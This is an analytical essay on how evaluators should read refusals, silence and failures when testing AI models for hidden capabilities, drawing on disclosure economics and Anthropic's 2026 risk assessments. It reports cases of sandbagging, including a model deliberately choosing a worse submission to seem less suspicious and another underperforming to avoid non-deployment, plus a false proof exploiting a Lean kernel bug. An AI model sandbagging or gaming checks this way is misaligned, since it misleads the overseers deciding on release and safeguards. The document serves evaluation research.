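# Reading Refusals and Silence as Evidence When Questioning Strategic AI Systems

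## Sandbagging, hidden knowledge and the kinds of non-answer

Before releasing a large AI model, its developer usually tests whether the model can do dangerous things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A tester sets the model a task, and its response counts towards a decision about release or safeguards. A model that completes the task can evidently do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may be holding back, and the two can look the same from outside. Refusals, evasions and claims of ignorance raise the same difficulty. Economists have long studied a version of this problem, in which an audience must decide what to conclude when a person or firm that might have evidence does not show it. In the AI version, the questioner is the person or institution that questions a model and acts on the result, and the respondent is the model.

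Anthropic ran into the problem in April 2026, when it assessed the risks of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, evaluators gave the model a secret password, told it never to reveal it, and had another AI system try to extract it over long conversations. In another, they asked the model to perform a harmless action at a particular low rate. A model with bad aims could use the first ability to keep those aims secret and the second to misbehave too rarely for anyone to notice. Mythos Preview scored lower on both tests than Claude Opus 4.6, an older and generally less capable model. It may have been worse at these tasks, or it may have been able to do better but had some reason not to, since a model that is bad at keeping secrets looks safer to the people deciding what to do with it.

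Anthropic could not rule out deliberate underperformance but thought it unlikely. In most situations, Mythos Preview guarded the password on each turn about as well as other models, or slightly better. Its weakness was prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. On the low-rate test, all the models tended to second-guess themselves when their method of choosing produced a "yes". The Opus models sometimes recovered and took the action, but Mythos Preview did so much less often. A model faking incompetence would have had to imitate these particular flaws while keeping its planning out of the written reasoning that the evaluators read, and Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could do this.

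That is a reasonable argument, though it relies on an estimate of how well the model can fake to settle a question about a different ability. One transcript, from a test of AI research skills, also provided some evidence against it. Mythos Preview had several unfairly good submissions to choose from and deliberately picked a worse-scoring one to appear less suspicious. Anthropic remained moderately confident that its results were sound, but less so than with earlier models.

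### Two ways of holding back

Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, define sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", and they point out that a model's developer may have as much reason to understate its abilities as the model does. "Strategic" here means deliberate, so a model that does badly because the evaluator wrote a confusing prompt or forgot to provide a tool is not sandbagging. Evaluators deal with that kind of unintended underperformance through elicitation, the methods for bringing out a model's full capability.

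*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures sandbagging by comparing a model's baseline results on a set of tasks with its results in a sandbagging condition. The gap is informative unless the model was already holding back at baseline, which the comparison would not detect.

Hidden knowledge is information that a model can use but does not reveal when asked. Anthropic's password test is an unusually clear example because the evaluators supplied the password and so knew the model had it. Outside the laboratory, the questioner seldom knows the model's knowledge state, meaning whether it has the information or capability in question. Suppose a model reviews a company's software and reports no security holes. It has hidden knowledge if it found a hole and kept quiet, but the report would read the same if it had simply missed the hole.

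Sandbagging and hiding knowledge overlap. A model that knows the right answer to a chemistry question and marks a wrong one is doing both. But a model can also hide a fact when nobody is testing it, and it can sandbag on a task that involves no particular fact to hide, such as writing fast code.

### Four kinds of non-answer

A non-answer is any response that doesn't give the questioner what they asked for. Refusals, "I don't know", evasions and failed attempts are all non-answers, but they can conceal different things.

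A refusal makes the lack of cooperation clear, but not whether the model knows the answer. A model may decline to explain how to culture a pathogen even if it has no usable idea how to do it. Many refusals happen because developers train models to decline certain subjects or types of request, whether or not the model knows the answer. Anthropic tried to separate this effect from others when it tested Mythos Preview's ability to carry out a secret side task. It ran the same test on a variant trained to comply with harmful requests, and the variant did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so reluctance to comply had probably not lowered the ordinary model's score. Anthropic acknowledged that this check could not rule out sandbagging for other reasons, particularly since the model could probably tell it was being tested.

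"I don't know" is a claim about what the speaker knows, so it can be false. It can hide both knowledge and unwillingness to answer. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* compares such hidden unwillingness to that of a parent who decides that a toddler has had enough raisins and says there are none left. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could draw pictures out of typed characters but often claimed to lack the skill when people asked for a subject it treated as harmful.

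An evasion gives the questioner something other than what they wanted, such as a general overview instead of the crucial step, or a long answer to a related question. It may leave out the part that matters, and a hurried grader may not notice. But a model with only a vague grasp of the subject would produce much the same text.

A failed attempt gives the questioner the least evidence, because the model appears to have cooperated. It submits broken code or a wrong answer, as a weaker model would. Van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also found that models could aim for a specific score, and they trained a Llama 3 model to imitate a less capable one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that people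 reading transcripts in a staged contest failed to detect this kind of close imitation.

### What a response is worth as evidence

A verifiable artifact is an output that can be checked without trusting its author, such as a program that anyone can run to see whether it works, or a formal proof that a computer can check line by line. Cheap talk is the economists' term for a statement that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener cannot check, such as "I don't know how to do this" or "I did my best." Cheap talk can still be useful when speaker and listener want the same outcome, but a questioner who suspects sandbagging doubts that they do.

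A model can show that it has an ability by using it, but it has no comparable way to show that it lacks one. In the economists' unraveling argument, withholding is pointless because the audience assumes the worst of silence. That argument relies on evidence that the respondent could have shown and the audience could have checked.

A non-answer may still shift the questioner's beliefs, and probability theory gives a way to say by how much. The prior is the probability that the questioner assigns to the model having the ability before the test. The posterior is the probability afterwards. What connects them is the likelihood ratio: how probable the response is if the model has the ability, divided by how probable it is if the model does not. The calculation is simplest in odds (a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1):

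posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can write a working attack on some piece of software, and the model fails a single test. A model without the ability would always fail, while a model with the ability that really tried would fail, say, 10% of the time. If the evaluator can rule out sandbagging, the failure is reassuring, because the likelihood ratio of 0.1 lowers the odds that the model has the ability from 1:1 to 1:10, which takes the probability from 50% to about 9%.

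If a capable model would hold back half the time, it fails with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55, and the same failure lowers the evaluator's probability that the model is capable only to about 35%. If a capable model would certainly hold back, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evaluator stays at 50% and the test provides no evidence.

The failure could never push the evaluator's estimate above 50%, because a model without the ability fails every time, and a model hiding the ability can't fail more often than that. A non-answer is evidence of hidden ability only if models that lack the ability usually respond in some other way. Unlike an ordinary failure on a hard programming task, a score far below chance on a multiple-choice test meets this condition, because a model that doesn't know the answers still gets some right by luck.

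The chance that a capable model would hold back is hard to estimate, because nobody can infer it from the test result and it depends heavily on what impression the model is trying to make.

### Looking capable and looking incapable

Sometimes a model wants to look capable, and sometimes it wants to look incapable. ("Wants" is shorthand here: it is enough that training or instructions push the model's responses towards one impression.)

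A coding model whose training rewarded it for finishing tasks has every reason to produce a program it can write, so a failure is good evidence that it can't. Its flattering claims, such as an assurance that the program works, deserve distrust, but the questioner can check them by asking for the program and running it. A skeptical questioner interprets a non-answer as whatever the respondent would least like them to believe, which here is that the model can't do the task. A model that can do the task can easily disprove this by writing the program.

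A test for dangerous capabilities may reverse the incentive to perform well. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a model may underperform where showing skill in biology or hacking could bring extra scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. A skeptic would therefore read a failure as a sign that the model is hiding the ability. A model that really lacks the ability cannot disprove this, because it can only keep failing. A questioner who always assumed the worst would go on treating harmless models as dangerous whatever they did.

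*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately created this second incentive. They gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Since the researchers supplied both the goal and the threshold, the result is better evidence that models can work out when sandbagging would serve a goal than that they would form such a goal on their own.

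The experiment also shows why a questioner cannot predict from a model's goal alone whether it will try to look more or less capable than it is. A model that aims to be deployed usually benefits from looking capable, but this one benefited from looking incapable because of the rule about how the evaluators would use the score. A single model can face both incentives if it takes a test of general usefulness and then a test of whether it can help with weapons.

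### Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report

These distinctions now matter in practice to the companies that build the models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a new assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would object to. The company bases its low estimate partly on the claim that its models probably cannot do much in secret. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

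A model that recognizes a test can adjust its performance. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic gave two broad reasons why a model might do this. The model could be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it could have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces.

Some tests require a model to be dishonest, for example by completing a side task without its supervisor noticing, and a model may do poorly on them because it is reluctant to deceive anyone. Developers presumably welcome that reluctance, but the score would still understate what the model could do if somebody trained the reluctance away. A model trying to get less monitoring could produce the same score, which would then be misleading about the model's aims as well as its skill. A model may also underperform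 because people told it to, in which case the motive is theirs.

Anthropic is responding partly by making tests harder to recognize, for example by building scenarios from transcripts of real internal work. It also plans to keep other sources of evidence that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after deployment. Outside scrutiny of this reasoning has so far been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

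Sandbagging can affect more than release decisions. Anthropic lists sandbagging on safety research among its eight pathways to catastrophic harm, since a model that quietly puts less effort into that research could weaken the safeguards on its successors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but doubts that underperformance from a lack of motivation would be, and thinks it already exists to some degree. If so, some models hold back without any strategy, and a questioner who changes the incentives may have no calculation to influence.

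## The unraveling argument and its premises

The unraveling argument is about respondents that do calculate, and economists first worked it out for sellers. Its standard form comes from two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In both, a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer doesn't. The seller cannot lie, because a false statement would be discovered, but may say as little as he likes. Grossman and Milgrom showed that a seller of poor goods cannot get a rational buyer to assume average quality by keeping quiet. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whom the buyer will never meet again.

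Grossman's example is a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises "at least six" on the label, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have made more money by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

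### Five grades

Suppose a respondent holds a certificate with a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The respondent can show the certificate or withhold it, but can't forge one. The questioner rewards the respondent according to the grade the questioner expects, and the respondent wants the highest reward possible.

A questioner who drew no conclusion from silence would value it at 3, the average of all five grades. Respondents with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing their certificates, which leaves only grades 1, 2 and 3 among the silent (a 3 gains nothing by disclosing). Their average is 2, so 3 is now too generous. If the questioner lowers its valuation to 2, respondents with a 3 disclose as well, and so on down:

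| Questioner values silence at | Grades that gain by disclosing | Grades left silent | Average of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |

The argument doesn't require anybody to follow this series of guesses and corrections to the end. In the first three rows, the questioner's valuation becomes wrong as soon as respondents react to it. In the last row, it stays right because the questioner values silence at 1, only respondents with a 1 are silent, and no one can gain by acting differently. Economists call this an equilibrium.

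No other equilibrium exists in this example. If respondents with two or more different grades stayed silent, the questioner would value silence at their average grade, and those with the highest grade would gain by disclosing. If only respondents with a single grade above 1 stayed silent, those with lower grades would stay silent too, to get the same reward. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, makes much the same argument by contradiction for grades on a continuous scale. The rounds of guessing would never finish in that case, but the equilibrium is still full disclosure.

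Partial disclosure doesn't help the respondent either. If it truthfully reports "3 or higher", the questioner can infer the grade is 3, because a respondent with a 4 would have reported "4 or higher".

Grossman stresses that the buyer needs no past experience with the seller. The buyer reasons from the seller's incentives, since only a seller with the worst product would find it best to say nothing. That would make the argument useful for new AI models, which have no track record when their developers first test them.

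Milgrom considers a case in which the buyer has decided to ignore whatever the seller says, so the seller says nothing informative. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the most common kind of equilibrium. Milgrom finds it unnatural, because a buyer who unexpectedly received precise evidence would be unlikely to ignore it. He therefore uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, which requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, and proves that the seller then always discloses everything relevant. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

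### Six premises

The conclusion depends on six premises about the respondent, the questioner and the evidence.

1. The questioner can check what the respondent discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world.
2. The questioner knows that the respondent has the evidence. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
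3. The questioner knows which belief the respondent wants to create. A buyer knows that the seller wants to make the product look good.
4. Disclosure is free. Grossman warns that his theorem does not hold if it is costly.
5. The questioner reads silence skeptically and adjusts finely to it, so that every small improvement in the expected grade brings the respondent a slightly better result.
6. The respondent anticipates all this. Otherwise it might keep quiet with a 4 in the hope that the questioner will assume a 5.

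Knowing that the respondent has the evidence also involves knowing what to ask for. Grossman notes in a footnote that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about. A seller's silence about a leaking pipe means little if nobody asked about the pipes. Similarly, an evaluator who has never thought of a particular dangerous ability doesn't know to ask an AI system about it.

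### When the questioner does not know the motive

Buyers can easily work out what a seller wants, but an AI model may have an incentive to look strong or weak, depending on the rules of the test.

Suppose that, in the five-grade example, half of all respondents want the questioner to expect a high grade, half want it to expect a low one, and the questioner can't tell them apart. If the questioner values silence at 3, respondents that want to look strong show their 4s and 5s and hide their 1s and 2s, while those that want to look weak do the opposite. The silent respondents still have an average grade of 3, so the questioner has no reason to lower its valuation and the unraveling never starts.

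Extra skepticism would not help, because a questioner who treated silence as a 1 would give every respondent trying to look weak the result it wants. The calculation also assumes, generously, that weak respondents can prove their weakness, which models usually can't do.

The respondent may also be unsure what the questioner wants. Finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng analyze this case in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In one of their examples, a politician is deciding whether to publish old tax returns. Some voters might admire a high income as a sign of success, while others might prefer a low one because it would excuse the low taxes the politician is known to have paid.

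Such uncertainty is not enough to stop the unraveling, because the politician can still estimate how well each possible return would be received on average, and those with the most to gain on average would publish first. Bond and Zeng add risk aversion. Suppose that half of all questioners give a respondent a reward equal to its grade, and the other half give 6 minus its grade. A respondent that discloses a 5 gets either 5 or 1. If only respondents with a 1 or a 5 are silent, both kinds of questioner expect a grade of 3 and give a reward of 3, so silence offers the same average reward without the risk. A respondent that discloses a 3 gets 3 from either kind of questioner, so it faces no risk. In Bond and Zeng's model, respondents with middling information disclose and those at both extremes stay silent.

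Bond and Zeng cite two studies that fit this pattern. In one, top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In the other, the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Other explanations are possible (everyone may already know which schools are at the top), but a skeptic who assumed the worst from silence would have badly misjudged the top schools and restaurants.

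A model that can't tell whether a test measures usefulness or dangerous skills is in roughly the politician's position. But the explanation applies to the model only if its choices depend on the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average, which is a lot to assume.

### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost to the model. It might be the expense of getting figures audited, or the harm done when competitors read them. Respondents with high grades still find disclosure worthwhile, but those below some threshold do not. Smith's slides give the condition that determines the threshold T when the cost is c:

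T − c = average grade of all respondents below T

A respondent at the threshold T gets T − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets the questioner's valuation of silence, which is the average value of respondents below the threshold. These two payoffs are equal.

If the grade can instead take any value from 1 to 5 with equal probability, the average below T is (1 + T)/2, so the condition gives T = 1 + 2c. With a cost of 0.5, respondents below grade 2 keep quiet, which is a quarter of them, and the questioner correctly values silence at 1.5. Half the respondents keep quiet at a cost of 1, and all of them do at a cost of 2. At the lower costs, silence still lowers the expected grade, but a questioner who read it as a 1 would be too harsh.

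*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) recounts Verrecchia's finding that the disclosure threshold rises with the cost of disclosure, and his later finding that it falls as the information becomes more precise. Withholding is more damaging when the information is precise, so an evaluator whose test measures an ability accurately should see less withholding than one with a noisy test, if the disadvantage of taking part is the same.

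Smith also points out that the firm would be better off if it could commit to never disclosing. Investors' estimates are right on average whether or not it discloses, so averaged over all possible grades, the firm gains nothing from disclosing and still pays the costs. A firm that already has good news finds this commitment hard to keep. The developer of an AI model could make such a commitment by training the model to refuse.

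Verrecchia's questioner knows how much disclosure costs. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, drop this assumption: the cost varies between respondents and only the respondent knows its own. They determine the questioner's valuation of silence, P, by a similar condition:

P = average grade of all respondents whose grade is below P + their own cost

Verrecchia's model is the special case in which every respondent has the same cost. If each respondent's cost is either zero or infinite, the equation describes a respondent that may have no evidence, the situation the economist Ronald Dye studied in 1985.

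Suppose that disclosure costs 1 for half the respondents and nothing for the rest, and the questioner can't tell which are which. The average cost is still 0.5, as in the example above, but the questioner now values silence at about 1.71 instead of 1.5. About 43% of the respondents with a cost stay silent, as do about 18% of those without one. Overall, about 30% are silent, up from 25%. This agrees with a general result in the paper that more uncertainty about costs makes disclosure less likely when costs are low or the grades are very uncertain.

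The 18% matter most to a questioner. These respondents could disclose without difficulty, and if everyone else could too, the unraveling would force them all to disclose. They can stay silent because the questioner may mistake them for respondents who have a good reason not to disclose.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that everyone may still disclose despite disclosure costs if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Those outcomes lower the valuation of silence so much that even a respondent with poor evidence would rather bear the cost of disclosing than stay silent. They call it a common mistake to say that disclosure costs "imply" strategic silence.

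They also fitted their model to earnings forecasts by company managers and estimated that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely. The forecasts included many negative surprises, which the classical models without random costs would rule out. Smith mentions other possible reasons for volunteering bad news, such as fearing lawsuits or wanting a reputation for candor, so the fit does not prove that varying costs are the cause.

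For an AI model, a cost in this sense is anything that discourages disclosure apart from what the questioner will conclude from it. A long proof has a cost if training penalized long answers. Instructions for making toxins have one if training penalized giving them, even when the evaluator has a legitimate reason to ask. The prospect of restrictions after a model demonstrates a dangerous skill is different, because the restrictions would result from what the questioner concludes, which gives the model a motive to look weak.

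The questioner rarely knows how strong these penalties are for a given request, so random costs describe its position better than Verrecchia's fixed cost. A model that isn't reluctant to answer a chemistry question can refuse without standing out, because many models are reluctant. Human respondents do something similar. Smith cites research on conference calls in which managers sometimes refused to answer questions about monetary amounts, locations and times. The researchers attributed this to wanting to protect proprietary information, but a manager with bad figures could presumably have given the same excuse.

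### When the decision is yes or no

In the five-grade example, the questioner gives a slightly better reward whenever it expects a higher grade, so a respondent with a 5 always has a reason to distinguish itself from one with a 4. In many real decisions, the respondent has no such reason because the questioner has only a few options and would choose the same one for either grade.

In the main example of *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer will take the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. In the simplest version, the seller earns money only from that bundle, so only the 0.75 threshold matters to him.

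Suppose the seller says "the quality is at least 0.5" whenever this is true. The average quality between 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, which meets the buyer's standard, so she takes the bundle. A seller whose bundle has a quality of 0.9 could prove it but has no need to, because he already has the sale. A seller whose bundle has a quality of 0.6 also makes the sale, although the buyer would have turned him down if she had known. Although no seller lies, half of the bundles she buys are below her standard.

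With more options, the seller's best arrangement can group high qualities with low ones. If he earns half as much from the product alone as from the bundle, he does best by sending the same message for qualities above about 0.69 and for qualities between 0.25 and about 0.31. The buyer takes the bundle because the average quality is high enough, even though some of what she gets is worse than anything he sells her without the add-on.

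Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of the same game. If the buyer takes "at least 0.5" to mean exactly 0.5, she declines the bundle, and sellers above 0.75 have to prove their quality to make a sale. Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure is among the best equilibria for the buyer, but nothing in the game itself ensures that the players reach it.

A release decision can work the same way. Suppose a company will release a coding model only if it expects the model's reliability to be at least grade 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the model's training makes it favor release. The model can hand over its full test record or a truthful summary. If the summary claims "grade 3 or higher" and the company assumes the average of grades 3, 4 and 5, it expects a 4 and releases the model. Models with any of these grades can get through with the same claim, so the company will release some grade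 3 models that fall below its standard.

With a threshold of 3, the company could do even worse. If it treats silence as a 3, the average value of the silent models, it releases every model, including those with a 1 or a 2. Models with a 5 have no reason to show their records. The company's estimate would be correct on average, which might make the mistake hard to notice.

A company that assumes the worst grade consistent with what it has seen avoids both mistakes. If the threshold is 4, models with a 4 or a 5 then have to show their records to be accepted. Models with a 1, 2 or 3 still gain nothing by showing their grade, because the company will reject them anyway. Their silence does not affect the decision, but the company would have to guess how much work a rejected model needs.

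Decisions with more possible outcomes would give models more reason to disclose. Milgrom's buyer can purchase any quantity, but when Shishkin and colleagues restrict the buyer to whole units, the seller withholds information. Releasing a model in stages, with wider access for each improvement the company can verify, would be closer to Milgrom's case.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, the company might instead add restrictions when it expects a grade of 4 or more. Treating silence as a 3 would let models with a 4 or a 5 hide their skill and avoid restrictions by staying silent, while treating it as a 5 would restrict every silent model, including the weak ones.

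The questioner may have limited attention as well as limited options. In a second model, Milgrom assumes that the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller then reports the most favorable items, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst item he was shown. The buyer is as skeptical as before, but he no longer learns everything the seller knows. An evaluator who has time to read only ten of a thousand transcripts, and lets the respondent choose them, should expect to see the ten most favorable to the respondent.

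### How people respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments. In a simple game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not disclosed. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs to check whether silence came from a misjudgment and, if so, whose.

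Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so the unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their own stated beliefs, but many were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

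So the senders were not making a mistake. In the five-grade example, suppose the questioner values silence at 2.5. Respondents with a 1 or a 2 then do best to stay silent, and the questioner overestimates them by a full grade on average, since their true average is 1.5. A respondent that disclosed a 2, as Grossman's argument predicts, would lose half a point. The experiment therefore gives more support to the premise that respondents anticipate the questioner's reaction than to the premise that questioners are skeptical. Its subjects were people, however, so it does not show whether AI models anticipate such reactions.

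The qualification about feedback is bad news for AI evaluators. A receiver who learns after each round what the silent sender was hiding can correct a belief that is too generous. An evaluator who gets a refusal usually never finds out what the model knew. An institution can partly make up for this by writing its reading of silence into its rules, so that it doesn't depend on how suspicious a particular evaluator happens to be. But a rule has to apply to the right cases, and the premises fit AI models unevenly:

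| Premise | First judgment for an AI respondent |
|---|---|
| The questioner can check disclosures | Holds for working code and machine-checked proofs. Fails for "I don't know" and "I did my best". |
| The questioner knows that the respondent has the evidence | Usually fails outside experiments in which researchers supplied the information themselves. |
| The questioner knows which belief the respondent wants to create | Plausible where training rewarded finished tasks. Doubtful in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model may want to look strong or weak. |
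| Disclosure is free | Roughly true for short, harmless answers. Fails where training penalized the content or length of the answer, and the questioner seldom knows by how much. |
| The questioner reads silence skeptically and adjusts finely to it | Within the questioner's control, but people tend to be too trusting and release decisions often turn on a single threshold. |
| The respondent anticipates this | Unsettled. Some models reason about how evaluators will use a score, but many refusals may involve no calculation. |

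## What an AI system can prove and what it cannot

The first of the six premises, that the questioner can check what the respondent discloses, is the easiest for an AI model to meet. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes some searching, but if the model answers 83 and 97, the evaluator can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing anything about the model.

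An artifact has to pass three tests to be good evidence of a capability:

1. Checking it is much cheaper than producing it.
2. The check does not rely on the author.
3. The author could not have made it without the capability.

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model has an ability if the model could have produced the answer without it. For example, a model that had memorized the factors of 8,051 would answer correctly even if it couldn't factor any other number.

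### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Outsiders had good reasons not to accept it on trust. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock market debut, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, so the company had an interest in looking capable. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also admitted to publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

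A day later, the proof had passed enough checks that none of this mattered. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms that Lean assumes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory check proofs this exhaustively by hand, but that there are generally too many steps to do so without a computer.

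The communities worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They first asked whether the code stated the right theorem. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, so the questioners did not depend on Alpöge or Claude for it. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem in Mathlib. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. They worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

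Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion, which a dishonest author could have slipped in.

Checking the proof took much less time than finding it, which took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. Compiling the code took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, and one independent checker verified the exported proof in under 28 minutes. Human referees are much slower. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes the review of a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99%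 sure" it was correct.

Even when checking a proof takes relatively little effort, it can require more computing power than one person has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave Buzzard temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores. A questioner who has to borrow the author's hardware still relies on the author a little, whereas many people checked the Riemann proof and could compare results.

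Claude also helped with that checking. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, under heavy human supervision. This is less circular than it sounds, because con-leche comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, which Lean's official kernel has checked, as Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). In addition, a programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote nanoda, another checker that accepted the Riemann proof.

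It helps to use several checkers because any one of them may have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The false proof exploited a bug in Lean's official kernel and also passed a week-old version of nanoda through an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after they received a report. In *Riemann con leche*, con-leche's developer, Breitner (2026), writes of not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But a model trying to look capable would have a reason to do so, so a questioner should use several checkers and keep them up to date.

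The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that anyone who believes a Lean-checked result without having studied the proof is still basically appealing to authority. That is true, but the authority belongs to the people who wrote and ran the checkers, so a questioner who distrusts the respondent can rely on them instead.

A more practical danger is that the code proves something other than what the author claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not said that it did). One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics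 does not add up* describes a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in the paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. It is safest for the questioner to write the formal statement or take it from a source that the respondent does not control.

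The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. No earlier proof existed to copy, so Alpöge and Claude together must have been able to find one. But no checker can work out how they divided the work, so the public has to rely on Alpöge's word that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Code, puzzles and explanations

Most tests of AI models ask for something much simpler than a 17-million-line proof:

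| Artifact | Cost of checking | Reliance on the author | Ways to produce it without the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Computer time, plus an expert's reading of the statement | None if the questioner supplies the statement | Copying a proof or getting help |
| Code run against hidden tests | Computer time, plus the work of writing the tests | None if the questioner runs the code | Copying code or seeing the tests beforehand |
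| Solution to a puzzle with a known answer | Almost nothing | None | Guessing or remembering the answer |
| Unsupported explanation | Often as much as working out the answer | Heavy | Writing fluently |

A questioner can check a model's program by running it on hidden tests, which are cases the model hasn't seen. If the model could see them, it might write a program that just looks up the expected outputs. Even hidden tests only sample a program's behavior, while a proof covers every case. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but one that fails on 0.01% of inputs passes them about 90% of the time. So the tests can show that a model can write a program that nearly always works, but they may miss a rare fault, including one the model put there on purpose.

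If the evaluator already knows the answer to a question, checking the model's response is easy, but the model may have guessed. Asking more questions soon makes luck an unlikely explanation, because someone guessing on four-option questions would get ten out of ten about once in a million attempts. Memorization is harder to rule out, and the evaluator may need to write new questions to do it. The evaluator also has to know the answers, which is impossible for problems that nobody has solved. Factoring avoids this difficulty, because an evaluator can confirm the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without having known them beforehand.

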